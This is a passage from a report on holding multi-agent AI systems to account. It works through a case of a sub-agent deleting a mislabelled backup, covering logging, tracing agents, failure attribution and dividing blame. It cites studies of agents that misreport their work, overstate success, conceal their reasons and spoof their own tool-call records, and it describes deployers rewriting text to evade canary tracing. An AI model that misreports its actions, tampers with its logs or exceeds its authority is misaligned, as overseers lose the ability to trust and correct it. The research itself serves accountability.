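In the backup case, the firm could have given the orchestrator a credential to delete five named environments before 2 a.m., and the orchestrator could have passed on part of that authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens that an agent can narrow but not widen when passing them on. With such a token, the attempt to delete the backup would have failed. But if the firm had authorised deleting everything whose name began with "test-", the credential would have covered "test-old", and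 the labelling mistake would have carried over into the signed record of authority.

Ordinary permissions are much less specific. OAuth is the standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an OAuth permission such as "files.read" does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients. Some payment systems are stricter. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates tied to the contents of the transaction.

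An agent's record of an approval is weaker evidence than the approval itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that requires a person to approve every outgoing email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log names a permission, the permission server shows that a user approved it, and four seconds later the mail gateway records delivery of the same file to the same address. For another email, sent to a press address, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the server has no matching approval. The second email breached the policy even if a person did confirm it in the chat window.

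*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. For example, if the orchestrator's identity is in doubt, a valid credential held by the sub-agent does not help.

### Who writes the log

Chan and colleagues define activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. Deployers can keep them, and so can the providers of the tools that agents use. Who keeps the logs matters because they can be altered. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Agents may also tamper with their own records. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion that found spoofed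 tool calls in about 7% of the agents' transcripts.

Storage that allows new entries but not edits makes tampering with a log harder, and signatures make tampering easier to detect, but neither reveals an event that nobody recorded. Zhao therefore separates a log's integrity from its completeness, and tests completeness by comparing the log with a second record that the agent does not write and that every relevant action must reach. The mail gateway keeps this second record in the email example, and the storage service could keep it for the backup.

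One authenticated violation is enough to contradict a claim that an agent always followed a policy, but supporting the claim requires records of every relevant action. If a record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

### What the backup log must contain

A log entry for the deletion of "test-old" would show that the sub-agent exceeded its authority, but it would not distinguish between the firm's bad label (A), the rule that the orchestrator dropped (B) and the sub-agent's failure to check (C), each of which needs different evidence.

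| Fault | What the records must show | Best source | What stays open without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong label | The label at 11.30 p.m., who set it and when, and proof that the resource held a backup | Storage service and backup software | Whether somebody changed the label afterwards |
| B: dropped rule | The orchestrator's full instructions, its full message to the sub-agent, and the sub-agent's system prompt | The system that carries messages between agents | Whether the firm ever gave the rule, or the sub-agent received it another way |
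| C: no check | Every attempt to read the contents before the deletion, including refused attempts | Storage service | Whether the sub-agent did not look, or the log missed it |

The entries also need a common reference number. Otherwise the investigator has to match messages to deletions by time, which is unreliable when several sub-agents work at once.

Fault C is the hardest to prove because it is an omission. A missing "read" entry is weak evidence unless the log is complete for the whole period before the deletion. If the storage service records deletions but not reads, which a firm might choose to save money, Fault C may be impossible to prove.

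*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records coherent across agents. That is sensible, since nobody else sees every handover. But if an outside supplier runs the orchestrator, that supplier holds the proof of fault B and also has the most to lose from it. Keeping a second copy of the message wherever the sub-agent runs would reduce the dependence on the supplier's records.

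### Why asking the agent is not enough

Agents' reports are often wrong even about what they did, so asking the sub-agent what it did and why is unreliable, although it would take much less work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. "Unfaithful" covers claims that went beyond the evidence as well as plainly false ones, so this is not a rate of lying. In a separate set of 339 claims from cases where the agent had backed down after a user's challenge, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. One agent said its repair ensured that certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every command meant to create them.

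Reports also omit most actions. Those studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentioned about one action in eleven. They also made the work look closer to the agent's stated plan than it was, and this distortion grew as the work departed further from the plan. This is particularly bad for detecting when an agent has exceeded its authority, because investigators are looking for actions outside the plan.

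An agent's stated reasons are harder to check than its actions, because a well-worded reason may have played no part in the decision. Telling the agent to be honest may not help. In an experiment from *Trilemma* (2026), agents that claimed a certain task had to say something false or misleading, reveal a confidential reason, or refuse to explain. False claims came from 28 of 100 agents when an instruction to be honest was added, compared with 30 without it. These rates may not hold in ordinary work, because the set-up gave agents a motive to conceal their reasons, but an agent under investigation for a damaging deletion might have a similar motive.

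*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) still argues for recording agents' stated reasons, because investigators can compare them with what the agents did. Suppose the sub-agent says it took "test-old" for a test environment because of the label. Investigators can check the log to see whether it read the label before deleting. If it did not, the explanation is false, but even if it did, the log cannot show that the label was the reason. A forum that simply accepted the explanation would shift blame towards the firm based only on the account of the agent that made the deletion.

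### Tracing an agent from outside

A stranger harmed by a firm's agent usually has no access to the firm's systems. Someone who receives hundreds of harassing messages from an agent can see what it does but not whose it is. The company that hosts the underlying model has logs tied to customer accounts, but it cannot tell which of its sessions produced the messages.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account running it. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive signal called a canary in something the agent will read. It notes the time and asks model hosts to search their logs for the canary within a narrow window around that time. A host that finds matching sessions can warn or suspend the account holder, or disclose the account through legal process.

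The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference code in a reply to the agent. When the deployer did not filter incoming text, the researchers recovered every code they had placed in conversations and in server responses during a hacking exercise. They recovered codes from web pages less reliably, because some agents summarise a page before passing it to the model, and the summary may omit the code.

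A deployer trying to avoid detection can rewrite all incoming text, which destroys exact codes. For this case, the researchers use combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and habits of speech. They draw a few properties at random from a longer list, keep the choice secret from the deployer, and count a session as a match if it shows enough of them. They tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent attempting hacking challenges. The table shows results with five planted properties. A match required at least three in conversations and at least four in the other settings.

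| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

At this setting, a deployer who knows the full list of properties can defeat the method in most conversations through targeted rewriting. False matches are a greater concern for accountability. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting, which requires at least six of nine properties to match, cuts this to about 20 but finds only 79.0% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a ranked list for human review. A unique code, if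 it survives, is much stronger evidence than a match of this kind.

The test conditions may make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text, and the false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. The method also cannot trace agents whose deployers run the model on their own machines, and it depends on the agent reading something new after the complaint. For a single completed deletion, an investigator could at best search for unusual text that the agent had read at the time. Even a correct match identifies only an account, and the account holder's instructions may have been reasonable.

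### What the records cost, and whom they name

Full logs are expensive to store and intrusive. When an agent handles somebody's email, shopping and bank account, its logs record much of what that person does. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use them for surveillance. They suggest matching the level of detail to the risk, and releasing identifiable records only for a compelling reason or with a third party's approval.

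The backup case suggests that some of this disclosure is avoidable. To establish fault C, the log has to show whether the sub-agent opened the backup, but it does not need a copy of the customer data. Establishing fault B requires the exact wording of the messages. Those messages may contain trade secrets, such as the prompts that make a supplier's orchestrator work, so the supplier may agree to show them to an independent examiner but not to its customer.

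Deleting logs quickly protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters. Chan and colleagues mention a "no-logging" service from Google that kept records for 72 hours. A firm might not notice that a backup is missing until it needs the backup months later.

Even a complete trail may lead to a person who had no real control over the agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka use the term "Human Oversight Nominalism" for assigning a person to oversee an AI system without giving them the means to do so. The firm's register might list an engineer as the sub-agent's owner, although nobody had told her about the overnight job and she had no power to stop it. To hold her personally responsible, a forum would need evidence that she received a warning in time, understood it and could have withdrawn the agent's credentials. Her recorded approval would not be enough because, as Zhao notes,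 an approval does not show what the approver understood.

Naming an owner in advance can still be useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends attaching accountability to agreed roles, so that it does not depend on finding a single decisive actor afterwards. This works well for deciding which department must answer questions or pay for repairs, but it is a poor basis for blaming the engineer.

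## Finding the step that caused the excess

A complete log would show every message and command that came before the backup's deletion, but not which of them caused the loss. Developers have the same problem whenever a long run goes wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small error can pass through many rounds of interaction before anything visibly fails, and that tracing it by hand becomes impractical as runs get longer.

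Automated failure attribution uses a program to search a trajectory that somebody has already judged a failure. The program returns one agent and one step as the cause. Researchers developed the method to debug agents that give wrong answers or leave tasks unfinished, so it needs some changes before it can explain why an agent exceeded its authority.

### Two definitions of the decisive error

The usual definition is counterfactual, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, state it formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take what agent i did at step t, replace it with a correct action, let the run continue from there, and call the result τ′. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

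Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several steps in one run meet this condition, the root cause is the earliest. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) justifies this choice by Occam's razor and by the tendency of early errors to cascade.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to catch invented facts lets it through. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier, because until then the run could still have recovered.

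The definitions can conflict, as in a small variant of the backup case. Suppose the firm had labelled the backup correctly and the sub-agent's job included checking contents before deletion.

| Step | Would correcting this step alone have saved the backup? | Could the backup still be saved after this step? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The orchestrator delegates the deletions and omits the rule about backups | Yes | Yes |
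| 2. The sub-agent lists the resources | No | Yes |
| 3. The sub-agent deletes them without checking the contents | Yes | No |
| 4. The orchestrator reports that the job is done | No | No |

The root cause is step 1 under the counterfactual definition and step 3 under the inevitability definition. Both answers are reasonable, because the orchestrator introduced the error and the sub-agent was the last safeguard against it. But given the same evidence, a forum that has not chosen a definition could blame either agent.

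In the original case, where the firm had also mislabelled the backup, adding the missing rule would not have been enough. Only correcting step 3 would have worked, so both definitions now point to the sub-agent. The orchestrator behaved identically in the two versions, but the firm's labelling mistake removes it from the finding. The label cannot be the root cause under either definition, because the firm set it before the run began.

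### From reading the log to tracing dependencies

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. Researchers usually test this on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed trajectories. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and range from 5 to 130 steps. The labels for the responsible agent and step come from expert agreement after several rounds of discussion, not from replays.

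Who&When came with three methods for asking a model which step in a log contains the mistake. The model can read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contains the mistake. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, using both published figures and their own re-runs. All three methods found the labelled step in 5% to 7% of the long logs and 16% to 18% of the short ones. Choosing a step at random did slightly better on the short logs, at 19%.

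One reason for these poor results is that later steps often look worse than the original mistake because they inherit it, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out. In the backup case, the deletion is the most alarming entry in the log, while the original mistake, the orchestrator's omission, is only a sentence missing from an ordinary message.

Other methods therefore try to reconstruct how the steps depend on each other. Wang, Wu and colleagues' method, CHIEF, first divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. A language model then describes what success in each subtask would have required. Working backwards from the end, CHIEF keeps as possible causes the subtasks, agents and steps that fell short, and discards those that only passed on a bad input or whose error a later step corrected. If the agents were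 stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if it kept repeating the same command despite errors, and to the executing agent if that agent kept failing while the planner tried new approaches.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, also traces errors through the dependencies between steps, and searches separately for loops. It selects up to four candidates and asks a language model whether a minimal repair of each would have prevented the failure. The CHIEF and EMFA papers both call this kind of reasoning counterfactual, but neither method reruns anything; both rely on a model's prediction of what would have happened.

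Investigators can also train a small model to find the step. StepFinder, from Zhu and colleagues, converts each step into a list of numbers and scores it with a neural network trained on about 4,000 synthetic failures. It takes 0.61 seconds for a short log. It also applies a penalty that grows with each later step, which raises its accuracy by about three percentage points. Favoring earlier steps as the likely source of error is sensible for debugging, but in an inquiry into blame it would amount to a presumption against whoever acted first, usually the orchestrator.

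### How often the methods are right

The table compares these methods on Who&When. All figures are percentages, and no method had access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
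| Step by step (2025) | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Repeated halving (2025) | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| StepFinder (2026) | not reported | 23.0 | not reported | 29.6 |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The StepFinder figures come from Zhu and colleagues and the rest from Liao and colleagues. CHIEF's own paper reports higher accuracy than Liao and colleagues found on three of the four measures, including 52.0% for steps in short logs. EMFA's step accuracy on short logs fell from 50% to about 40% when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with any of three newer models.

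More capable models have also improved the simplest method, direct questioning. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 identified the labelled step in 39.3% of long logs this way, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 52.4% of short ones. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long logs. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the percentages imply that the study tested only 28 long and 63 short logs. On the long logs, Opus 4.8's lead over EMFA is about two cases.

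Accuracy can be much higher on a different benchmark. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3% accuracy in identifying the step and 81.0% in identifying the agent on the TracerTraj benchmark. StepFinder identified the step with 52.7% accuracy in the same test, about twice its accuracy on Who&When, so a large part of the difference comes from the benchmark and the training data.

Some of the measured error may also come from the labels. Chen and colleagues had experts independently annotate 220 failed runs. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the agent responsible and 0.64 for the step. The experts then settled uncertain cases by discussion. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, object that a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct will reject an equally good repair at another step. They also cite a finding that always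 naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing benchmarks, so a high score may reflect where the labelled errors tend to fall.

Even so, a method that picks the wrong step in half of short logs and most long ones is not accurate enough to settle who is to blame. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that its attribution method is a diagnostic aid, not an automated mechanism for accountability. It is more realistic to use such methods to give a human investigator a shortlist. StepFinder's top three candidates included the labelled step in 60.3% of short logs and 30.5% of long ones.

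Fuller records make attribution considerably more accurate. Who&When records only each agent's outputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, also records each agent's inputs and configuration, and the system's design. With all of this and the correct answer supplied, their method found the right step in 30% of cases and the right agent in 66%. With outputs alone, the figures were 17% and 54%. Removing just the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the improvement in finding the step.

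### What a model encodes and what it answers

Zheng and colleagues investigated whether models give poor answers because they lack the relevant information. They used linear probes to test seven small open-weight models with up to seven billion parameters. These probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations at the end of each step and score how likely that step is to be the labelled error.

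The probes beat the best of three prompting methods for every model. With Qwen 7B, for example, the best prompt found the right step in 14.3% of short logs and the probe found it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this the "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They tried to close it with grafting, which identifies the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and feeds their signal into the parts that produce the answer. Grafting improved step accuracy over prompting for all seven models, and raised Qwen 7B's to 30.2% on short logs. But it sometimes made the choice of agent worse. On long logs, Qwen 7B's agent accuracy was 32.1% with grafting and 64.3% with the best prompt.

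The name "knows-but-won't-say" overstates the result. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labelled failures, so part of the gap may reflect that training. The model also may not use the information that a classifier can extract from it. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only limited separation between root-cause steps and other steps in models' internal states. The two findings are compatible, because the probes never exceeded 29% on long logs. Zheng and colleagues did not probe larger models, so it is unclear whether those have a similar gap.

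### Replaying the run with a correction

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to restore the system to the moment before the suspect step, change the action, and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis use this to score how well models diagnose failures. Their agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. Its score is

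(share of continuations that succeed after the replacement) − (share that succeed after the original action),

with five continuations for each. The subtraction matters because an agent may succeed on a second try even if nobody corrects anything.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, with a net improvement of 51.3 percentage points. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The score also measures whether an intervention works, which Canale and Soulis distinguish from finding the earliest cause.

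These failures were unusually stable because Canale and Soulis kept only those where the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts and where at most 20% of restarts succeeded without help. A rare lapse is harder to study this way. If the sub-agent skips its check one night in fifty, the backup would usually survive a replay from the orchestrator's message with or without the missing rule, so five continuations could not show whether the rule made a difference.

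Replays can also diverge from the original run for reasons unrelated to the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states from a simulated task in which tools failed at random, with a scripted agent in place of a language model. They restored each state five times, and the five continuations always matched each other. But the continuations differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The mismatches arose because the saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every replay matched the original.

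Comparing replays only with each other would have missed this problem. In the backup case, an investigator might add the missing rule, see the backup survive, and conclude that the omission caused the loss, when the backup survived only because the deletion tool timed out during the replay. Replaying the run without the added rule and comparing the result with the original would help expose the mistake. It's unclear how often such divergence changes a conclusion. The scripted agent retried failed calls, and none of the divergences affected its final result. With a language model hosted by another company, exact replay may be impossible, so an investigator would have to compare success rates over many runs.

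So far, replay has made attribution only slightly more accurate when the model doing it already has full records. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### When no single correction is enough

The counterfactual definition assumes that correcting one step can make a failed run succeed. For five of the 62 failures that Canale and Soulis studied, no model found a correction that worked. The models may have missed the right action, or there may have been no single action that would work.

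For such cases, *DCFA* defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. In its example, three agents had to find the character missing from a short program. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators. The orchestrator passed them on without checking at step 9, and another agent invented a solution from them at step 12. According to *DCFA*, correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped without fully resolving the failure, but step 12 is the decisive error because correcting it would have helped most.

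This rule always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on the order in which the steps are corrected. *DCFA* has a language model estimate how much each step's correction adds once all the earlier steps are correct. In the version of the backup case with the correct label, adding the missing rule is enough to save the backup. A check by the sub-agent then adds nothing, so the orchestrator appears solely responsible. Correcting the sub-agent first would make the sub-agent appear solely responsible instead.

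Jiang and colleagues' formal definition allows for several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps, but their test of step accuracy is still based on finding one root fault. Listing the contributors would describe the backup case better than naming one, but it would not determine each contributor's share of responsibility.

### An excess in a run that succeeded

All these methods start from a failed task, but an excess can also occur in a run that succeeds, as it often did in AuthorizationBench. If the sub-agent deletes the five test environments and the backup, it has fulfilled the firm's request, so Z(τ) is 0 and there is no failure to attribute.

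One change is to replace the test for failure with a test for excess. Let E(τ) be 1 if any part of the footprint falls outside the authorised scope, and 0 otherwise. A decisive error is then a step whose correction changes E from 1 to 0. The corrected run should also complete the task, or stop and consult the principal if the task cannot be finished within the scope. Without that condition, doing nothing would count as a successful correction.

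Like any measure of excess, E has to cover actions and sensitive reads as well as the final state. Each excess in a run needs its own attribution. If an agent archives some of Emily's emails and deletes others, the two acts may have different causes.

The choice of definition also matters more here. For an irreversible act such as the deletion, the step that makes the excess inevitable is usually the act itself, which is already in the log. A counterfactual search can identify an earlier step, such as the message or plan that led to the act.

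Reading the log is a weak way to find the step that caused the excess. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of 150 traces in which verification failures were common even in successful runs. If the sub-agent habitually deletes without checking and usually does no harm, the missing check on the night of the loss doesn't by itself show why the loss happened that night.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose experiments that keep the state of the system fixed and change only what the agent has been told. To test the effect of the orchestrator's omission, an investigator could restore an isolated copy of the system to the moment before the deletion and add the missing rule to the sub-agent's instructions. In a control run, they would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case any added text changes the agent's behaviour. But with the label still wrong, the backup would be lost in both runs and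 the omission would seem harmless, so the investigator would also need a run with both the rule added and the label corrected.

Some existing work comes close to attributing an excess. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined whether the malicious content that leads agents into unsafe actions arrives mainly through online services or local files. Their data, from a safety benchmark with 24,000 trajectories, showed no clear difference between the two after adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour. Services had carried the content in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, but this mostly reflected how the benchmark was built, since services also carried it in 84.6% of the classified test tasks.

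Canale and Soulis's replay test is closer to what an investigator would need, because its checker compares the final state with the exact effects the task required. An agent that pays the right refund and also cancels an unrelated order would fail. But the checker returns only pass or fail, so an unauthorised cancellation counts the same as a missed refund. It also measures net changes in stock, so an agent could make an unauthorised adjustment, reverse it and still pass.

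## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

Even after an investigator has established all three faults in the backup case, somebody still has to decide how much of the $90,000 loss to attribute to the firm's wrong label (A), the orchestrator's dropped rule (B) and the sub-agent's missing check (C). In symbols, the firm loses the backup whenever

C and (A or B).

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have developed several ways to work out, from a condition like this, which contributors caused the outcome or what share of the responsibility each one bears. The results differ, sometimes by tens of thousands of dollars.

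### The but-for test

A fault is a but-for cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. To apply the test, an investigator imagines correcting one fault at a time and leaving the others in place. Correcting only the label or adding only the rule would not have saved the backup, but a check of the contents would have, so only the missing check (C) is a but-for cause. The firm can point to the missing rule and the orchestrator's supplier to the wrong label, so each escapes because the other's mistake would have led to the loss anyway. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the same weakness with an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, so by this test no voter caused the victory.

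### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that deals with such cases. Roughly, a fault is an actual cause if the loss would have depended on it under some contingency, meaning after a change to some of the other facts. Chockler and Halpern use an early version of this definition, which works as follows for the wrong label:

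1. The label was wrong and the backup was lost, so both events happened.
2. Suppose the orchestrator had passed on the rule. The loss then depends on the label, because the sub-agent deletes a mislabelled backup and spares a correctly labelled one.
3. The supposed change does not prevent the loss by itself. With the rule passed on and the label still wrong, the backup is lost as before.

The wrong label is therefore an actual cause. The dropped rule is also one, because keeping it would have prevented the outcome if the label had been right. The missing check is a third, because the check would have prevented the outcome even with the wrong label and the dropped rule.

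*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a later, stricter version of the definition, which allows an investigator to hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The rule had been dropped, so the wrong label alone no longer counts as a cause. The wrong label and the dropped rule together form one cause, and the missing check is another.

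Chockler and Halpern add a measure of degree. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter's degree is 1.

| Fault | Other changes needed | k | Degree |
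|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong label | The orchestrator passes on the rule | 1 | 1/2 |
| B: dropped rule | The firm labels the backup correctly | 1 | 1/2 |
| C: no check | None | 0 | 1 |

These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the loss. Scaling them to add up to 1 would charge $45,000 to the sub-agent and $22,500 each to the firm and the orchestrator, but the definition does not justify this. A degree measures how close a fault came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

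Degrees of responsibility also depend on how much detail the causal model contains. Chockler and Halpern consider Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Both throws are causes in a model that records only who threw, but Billy's throw is no longer a cause if the model also records whose rock hit.

The orchestrator's supplier could similarly argue that, because of the label, the sub-agent never recognised the backup as a backup and so had no occasion to apply a rule about backups. If the forum accepts this and models the two routes to the deletion separately, the orchestrator's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0. The firm's degree rises to 1 if the forum is willing to consider a far-fetched contingency in which the label is right, both other faults are present and the backup survives anyway. Otherwise it stays at 1/2.

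Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no single right model. He sees this as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model better describes what happened. That is fair, but a degree of responsibility is then only as well justified as the forum's choice of model, and each party has an interest in a different one.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides the whole of a total among its contributors. Applied here, it adds the faults one at a time to a night with none and assigns the entire loss to the fault that makes it inevitable. Each fault's share is the average loss assigned to it over every possible order.

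| Order of faults | Fault that completes the loss |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The missing check completes the loss in four of the six orders, so the sub-agent's share is 4/6 of $90,000, or $60,000. The wrong label and the dropped rule each complete it in one order, so their shares are $15,000 each. Correcting the faults one at a time, instead of adding them, gives the same shares. Averaging over the orders also removes the dependence on order that affects *DCFA*'s rule for finding the decisive step.

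The three methods measure different things. The but-for test checks whether correcting one fault, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented the loss. The degree of responsibility depends on the fewest other changes needed before correcting the fault would prevent the loss. The Shapley value is based on every combination of faults, and the shares must add up to the loss, so a larger share for one contributor leaves less for the rest.

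Oddly, that constraint means one contributor's mistake can reduce another's share. If the orchestrator had passed on the rule, the loss would have required both the wrong label and the missing check, and the firm and the sub-agent would each have owed $45,000. The orchestrator's mistake cuts the firm's share to $15,000 and raises the sub-agent's to $60,000, although neither behaved any differently. This makes some sense, since the check was now the only safeguard against two errors, but the firm still owes $30,000 less because the orchestrator was also careless.

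### What a rule for sharing blame should achieve

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the Shapley value with four alternatives. They study teams of software agents that act over many steps towards a common goal. The amount of blame to distribute is the gap between the best result the team could have expected and the result its members' policies lead to (an agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions). The alternatives are:

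- *Marginal contribution* blames each party for what it could have saved by changing its own conduct alone, and so puts the but-for test into money.
- *Max-efficient rationality* distributes as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have saved.
- The *Banzhaf index* resembles the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every combination of the other parties.
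- *Average participation*, the researchers' own method, takes each possible group in turn, divides what the group could have saved equally among the members who make any difference, and averages over all groups.

In the backup case, the sub-agent could have saved the $90,000 alone, and so could the firm and the orchestrator acting together, but neither of those two could have saved anything alone. The five methods then give these amounts:

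| Method | Firm (A) | Orchestrator (B) | Sub-agent (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | $0 | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Max-efficient rationality | $0 | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Shapley value | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Banzhaf index | $22,500 | $22,500 | $67,500 | $112,500 |
| Average participation | $17,143 | $17,143 | $30,000 | $64,286 |

Under the Banzhaf index, the blame assigned to all contributors adds up to more than the loss, while under average participation it adds up to less. Triantafyllou and colleagues judge the methods against a list of properties, including whether total blame equals the loss.

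| Property | Requirement | Methods that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame never exceeds the loss | Max-efficient rationality, Shapley, average participation |
| Efficiency | Total blame equals the loss | Shapley |
| Rationality | No group gets more blame than it could have saved by itself | Max-efficient rationality |
| Symmetry | Parties that make the same difference get the same blame | All except max-efficient rationality |
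| Invariance | A party that makes no difference to any group gets no blame | All five |
| Contribution monotonicity | Blame depends only on the difference a party makes to each group, and never falls as that difference grows | Marginal contribution, Shapley, Banzhaf |
| Performance monotonicity | A party never gets more blame for adopting a policy that works at least as well | Marginal contribution |

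Average participation satisfies weaker versions of efficiency and performance monotonicity. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together, but it violates rationality. In the backup case, it assigns the firm a share of $15,000 even though a correct label alone would have saved nothing.

Performance monotonicity, the requirement that a party never get more blame for doing better, matters most if the purpose of blame is to improve conduct. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine it with efficiency (distributing the whole loss), symmetry (treating equal contributors equally) and invariance (sparing those who made no difference). A forum that wants those three properties must therefore accept that better conduct will sometimes bring more blame.

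Their first experiment shows this. Two agents steer one figure across a grid with hazards, and the second agent can override the first for a small penalty. The second agent plans its overrides using a model of the first, which may be wrong. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the second agent received the least blame when its model was correct. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it could have reduced its blame by planning with an incorrect model.

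Another experiment tested the methods when improvement requires coordination. Four agents all made the wrong choice at every step, and the researchers varied how many would have had to choose differently to earn the reward. When one was enough, the blame assigned by marginal contribution added up to more than the loss. When two were necessary, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, because no agent could have improved the result alone. The blame assigned by the Shapley value added up to the loss in every case.

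The simulations were small enough that the researchers could calculate the best policy for every possible group. With 20 contributors there are over a million groups, and nobody knows the best policy for an agent built on a language model. In a real inquiry, the amounts would depend on somebody's estimate of what each group could have prevented.

### Missing records and the danger of under-blaming

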